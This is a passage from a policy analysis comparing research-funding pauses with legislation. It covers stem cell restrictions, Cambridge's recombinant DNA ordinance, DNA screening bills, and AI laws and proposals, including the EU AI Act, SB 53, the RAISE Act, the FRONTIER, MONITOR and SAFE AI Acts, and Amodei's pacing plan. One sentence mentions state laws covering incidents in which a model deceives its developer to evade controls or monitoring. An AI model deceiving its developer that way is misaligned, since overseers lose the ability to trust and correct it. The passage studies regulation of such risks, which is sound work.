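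| Country group | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Flexible | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |

The constrained countries' share of embryonic stem cell papers was less than half their share in either comparison field. The United States, which had only withheld money, showed no such gap over the decade.

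The laws may not explain the whole difference, because the classification mixes laws with attitudes. A country could count as constrained because of explicit policies or prevailing cultural norms, and it kept the same label throughout, even if its rules changed. Where most people object to embryo research, few scientists may choose it and few donors may support it, whatever the law allows. A country can also fall well short in one field without any prohibition. The researchers classed China as flexible, yet it produced 6% of the embryonic stem cell papers, compared with 11% and 13% in the other two fields. Germany's gap was proportionally about the same, at 4% compared with 8% and 7%.

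Britain is a counterexample. It licensed every laboratory that used embryos and still produced 8% of the papers, compared with 6% in each comparison field. A rule that covers everyone reduces research only if it forbids something people would otherwise do.

Vakili and colleagues argue that restrictions tend to drive research to more permissive places, but the shares of papers from each group of countries can't establish this. If 100 papers were divided as in other stem cell research, 28 would come from constrained countries, 43 from flexible ones and 29 from the United States. If the constrained countries wrote only 9 of their 28 and nobody elsewhere wrote any more than before, the total would fall to 81 and the shares would become 11%, 53% and 36%, very close to what the researchers found. The constrained countries would also have an 11% share if they wrote 11 papers and other countries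 replaced every missing one, keeping the total at 100.

On these figures, the constrained countries produced 61% to 68% less than expected, but the worldwide loss could have been anywhere from zero to 19%. The drop within those countries might satisfy a government that objects to destroying embryos on its own territory, but a government that fears a pandemic would care about the worldwide loss.

The choice of research partners is better evidence of movement. From 2002 to 2010, American scientists in the field wrote papers with colleagues in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times as often in the comparison fields. American scientists were evidently choosing partners in countries where the work was easier to do, and laboratories in constrained countries probably lost collaborations as a result.

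### Turning a funder's rules into law

Legislators can cover private laboratories by taking the rule that a funder already applies to its grantees and extending it to everyone else.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated recombinant DNA research regardless of who funded it. NIH had issued safety guidelines in June 1976, but they bound only researchers with federal support. Harvard was planning a laboratory for some of the riskier work, and residents were alarmed. In July the city council voted for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended while a board of local residents studied the question. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that made the federal guidelines, with some extra safeguards, binding on every laboratory in the city.

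Congress considered bills to do the same nationally in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. The gap mattered little at first because few companies were doing the work. In Cambridge, the ordinance was already in place when companies arrived. The council revised it in 1981 with commercial laboratories in mind, and Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, set up there soon afterwards. Local regulation did not keep the industry away, since Cambridge later became one of its main centres. Companies may have preferred a city that had already settled its rules to one where a public dispute could still break out.

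Congress now faces a similar choice about synthetic DNA. The November 2026 screening policy binds only those who take federal research money. According to NTI, the policy's text favours applying it to all orders but provides no way to enforce that. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would write screening requirements into law. NTI wants their sponsors to merge them into one law that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, whether or not the buyer has federal funds.

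Such a law would end the price advantage of suppliers that skip screening. It would also be harder to undo than the present policy, which a future administration can revise on its own. But like that policy, it would not restrict lawful private experiments.

### AI laws already enacted

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that apply to AI developers regardless of who funds them. Whether a law applies depends on the model and the company. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

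The last of these powers applies to models on the European market. The Act expressly exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. If a company trained a model in California and used it only to help its own researchers, there would probably be no model on the European market for the Commission to withdraw.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis from a technology policy think tank, notes that the state laws cover incidents in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. New York's legislature originally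 voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that prohibition.

Neither state can order a company to stop training a model. California's law could enforce a halt indirectly, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company whose framework promises to stop at a certain level of danger would therefore break the law by continuing. But it could rewrite the promise first, as long as it published the change and its reasons. The penalty is also trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars each quarter on computing.

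By June 2026 three states had laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The federal draft it discusses could have overridden all three. A law can leave out private laboratories even if it applies regardless of who funds them, as this draft did. According to FPF, it covered only frontier developers with gross revenue above $50 million, whereas the state laws use revenue only to identify *large* developers. The federal draft would not have covered a new laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product at all.

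### Three federal proposals

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, turned the core of that draft into the *FRONTIER Act*. The House text describes its purpose as federal oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". Congress can regulate commerce without a company's consent, and in *Landor* the Supreme Court contrasted this kind of power with spending.

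Trahan has since revised the bill, and two others have followed. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act came out on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far the government's power would extend beyond finished models to the research that produces them.

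| Proposal | Control over models | Direct limit on the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Government may block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | None |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models need approval before release | None |
| SAFE AI Act | Models must meet federal standards, and government evaluators test them before internal or external use | Regulator may limit growth in capabilities or in the inputs to development |

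Control over release is weak protection against the danger in the earlier example, AI that speeds up AI research, because a company could keep an unapproved model in-house and use it to build the next one. The company would lose sales, but with enough cash it could carry on for some time. The SAFE AI Act addresses this more directly by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally.

It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing centre, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Of the three proposals, only this one clearly covers research itself.

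Using that power would be difficult. A limit on capability growth needs an agreed measure of growth, and METR's estimate for Anthropic had a wide margin of error. A company accused of going too fast could dispute the figure for months. Computing is easier to measure, but METR did not think it explained the recent acceleration, so a limit on it might miss the main cause while still slowing the work. The centre would also need many more staff than its current budget can support.

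A fourth bill, proposed by Representative Ted Lieu, has a narrower aim. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order could contain a model already causing harm, but it does not by itself halt the research that produces the model's successors.

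### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems without people directing the work. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but would give the government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

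Even this modest delay could do more than a grant pause. If a company produces a much stronger model every 180 days and all progress stops during the 60-to-90-day wait, each cycle would take 240 to 270 days, and research would run at 67% to 75% of its former speed. A company that had doubled its rate of improvement would slow to 1.3 to 1.5 times the old rate. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait. A grant pause, by comparison, would stop at most about 8% of frontier research.

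Critics suspect the motive behind the plan. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says that Amodei's proposals have met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But in the same week, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for standards to keep people in control of the future, according to Hashim and colleagues.

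The criticism that such rules favor large companies is partly right, because large companies can absorb the cost of auditors and embedded evaluators more easily than small ones. Whether a speed limit on AI development would also protect the leader depends on its design. Suppose a leading company has a capability score of 100 and a rival has 80. If the law lets each improve by 10% a year and both do, they reach 110 and 88 after one year, and the rival never catches up. If the law temporarily caps everyone at 110, the leader has to wait there while the rival closes the gap. Congress could answer much of the criticism by choosing a temporary cap.

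Amodei's motive doesn't settle whether the rule is good. Anthropic would gain from limits that held back its rivals, but it would also lose some control over its own research, which it could have kept by saying nothing. The more useful objection is that a frontier company knows far more than Congress about which limits would bind, so legislators need advice from people with nothing to gain from the answer.

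### A day or eighteen months

An agency can stop making grants in a day, but Congress acts much more slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September 2026. The original FRONTIER Act took seven weeks to go from discussion draft to introduced bill, which the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes as fast.

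Politics could add to the delay. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the outlook to change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but warns that the White House may be unreceptive. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends must also start again in the next one.

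Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. At the doubled pace METR estimated, Anthropic would make as much progress in those 18 months as it previously made in three years.

For a rough estimate of how much a statute's delay matters, suppose a grant pause stops 8% of frontier research from the first day, while a statute stops 90% but takes 18 months to pass and another 18 to take effect. Over five years, the pause stops the equivalent of about five months of research and the statute stops nearly 22 months. The pause stops more only over periods shorter than about three years and four months, and by then it has stopped only about three months of research. The 90% is an assumption, and a statute that controlled only the release of models might stop very little research.

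Funding rules also take much longer to issue when they do more than refuse money. The White House took almost 15 months to issue its 2026 policy on risky pathogen research and 18 months for the one on DNA screening. Officials had to define the restricted work, set up reporting and give institutions time to comply, the same tasks that slow down a statute.

Legislators can move quickly when the rule is simple. In November 2001 an English court ruled that the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 did not cover embryos made by cloning, so no law stopped anyone from trying to clone a baby. Within three weeks, Parliament banned implanting such embryos. Higher courts later overturned the ruling. The ban was easy to pass because almost nobody defended the practice and it needed no standards, inspectors or measurements. A ban on a particular kind of AI research would have powerful opponents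 and be much harder to define.

Congress can also do the slow work of legislating in advance, by giving an official a power to use later. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the bill became law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Emergency powers such as those in the Defense Production Act already work this way, and the rules on listed pathogens also bind laboratories regardless of who funds them. Once such a law exists, using it can be as quick as suspending a grant, and it covers companies that have never applied for one.

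### Research that moves abroad

A funding pause can push research into other countries by driving out scientists who, like Pedersen, want public money. A prohibition gives scientists with private backers a reason to leave as well.

The Cambridge moratorium displaced research on a small scale. Tom Maniatis, a molecular biologist at Harvard, could not do his gene-cloning work in the city, so he moved it to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York and then to the California Institute of Technology. He returned to Harvard a few years later, once the rules had settled. Moving was easy for him because the restriction covered one city and the equipment was ordinary.

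Governments can make leaving the country less useful. Germany's Stem Cell Act controlled both imported stem cells and those already in the country. German scientists also feared prosecution at home for joining foreign projects on newer cell lines, until a 2008 amendment limited the law to work inside Germany. But a country that punishes its scientists for lawful work abroad may lose them permanently.

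A frontier AI company would find it harder to leave than Maniatis did. Its staff could move within months, but it would need computing capacity that takes years to build, and American export controls restrict where advanced chips can go. It would probably still want American customers, so Congress could apply a limit to any company that sells in the United States, wherever it trains its models, much as the EU does for companies that sell in its market.

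That would not restrain a developer that is already abroad and can do without American customers. Amodei gives this as one reason for rejecting a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. An American statute could bind all laboratories in the country, whoever funds them, but only Chinese law or an agreement that China chose to enforce would bind a Chinese one.
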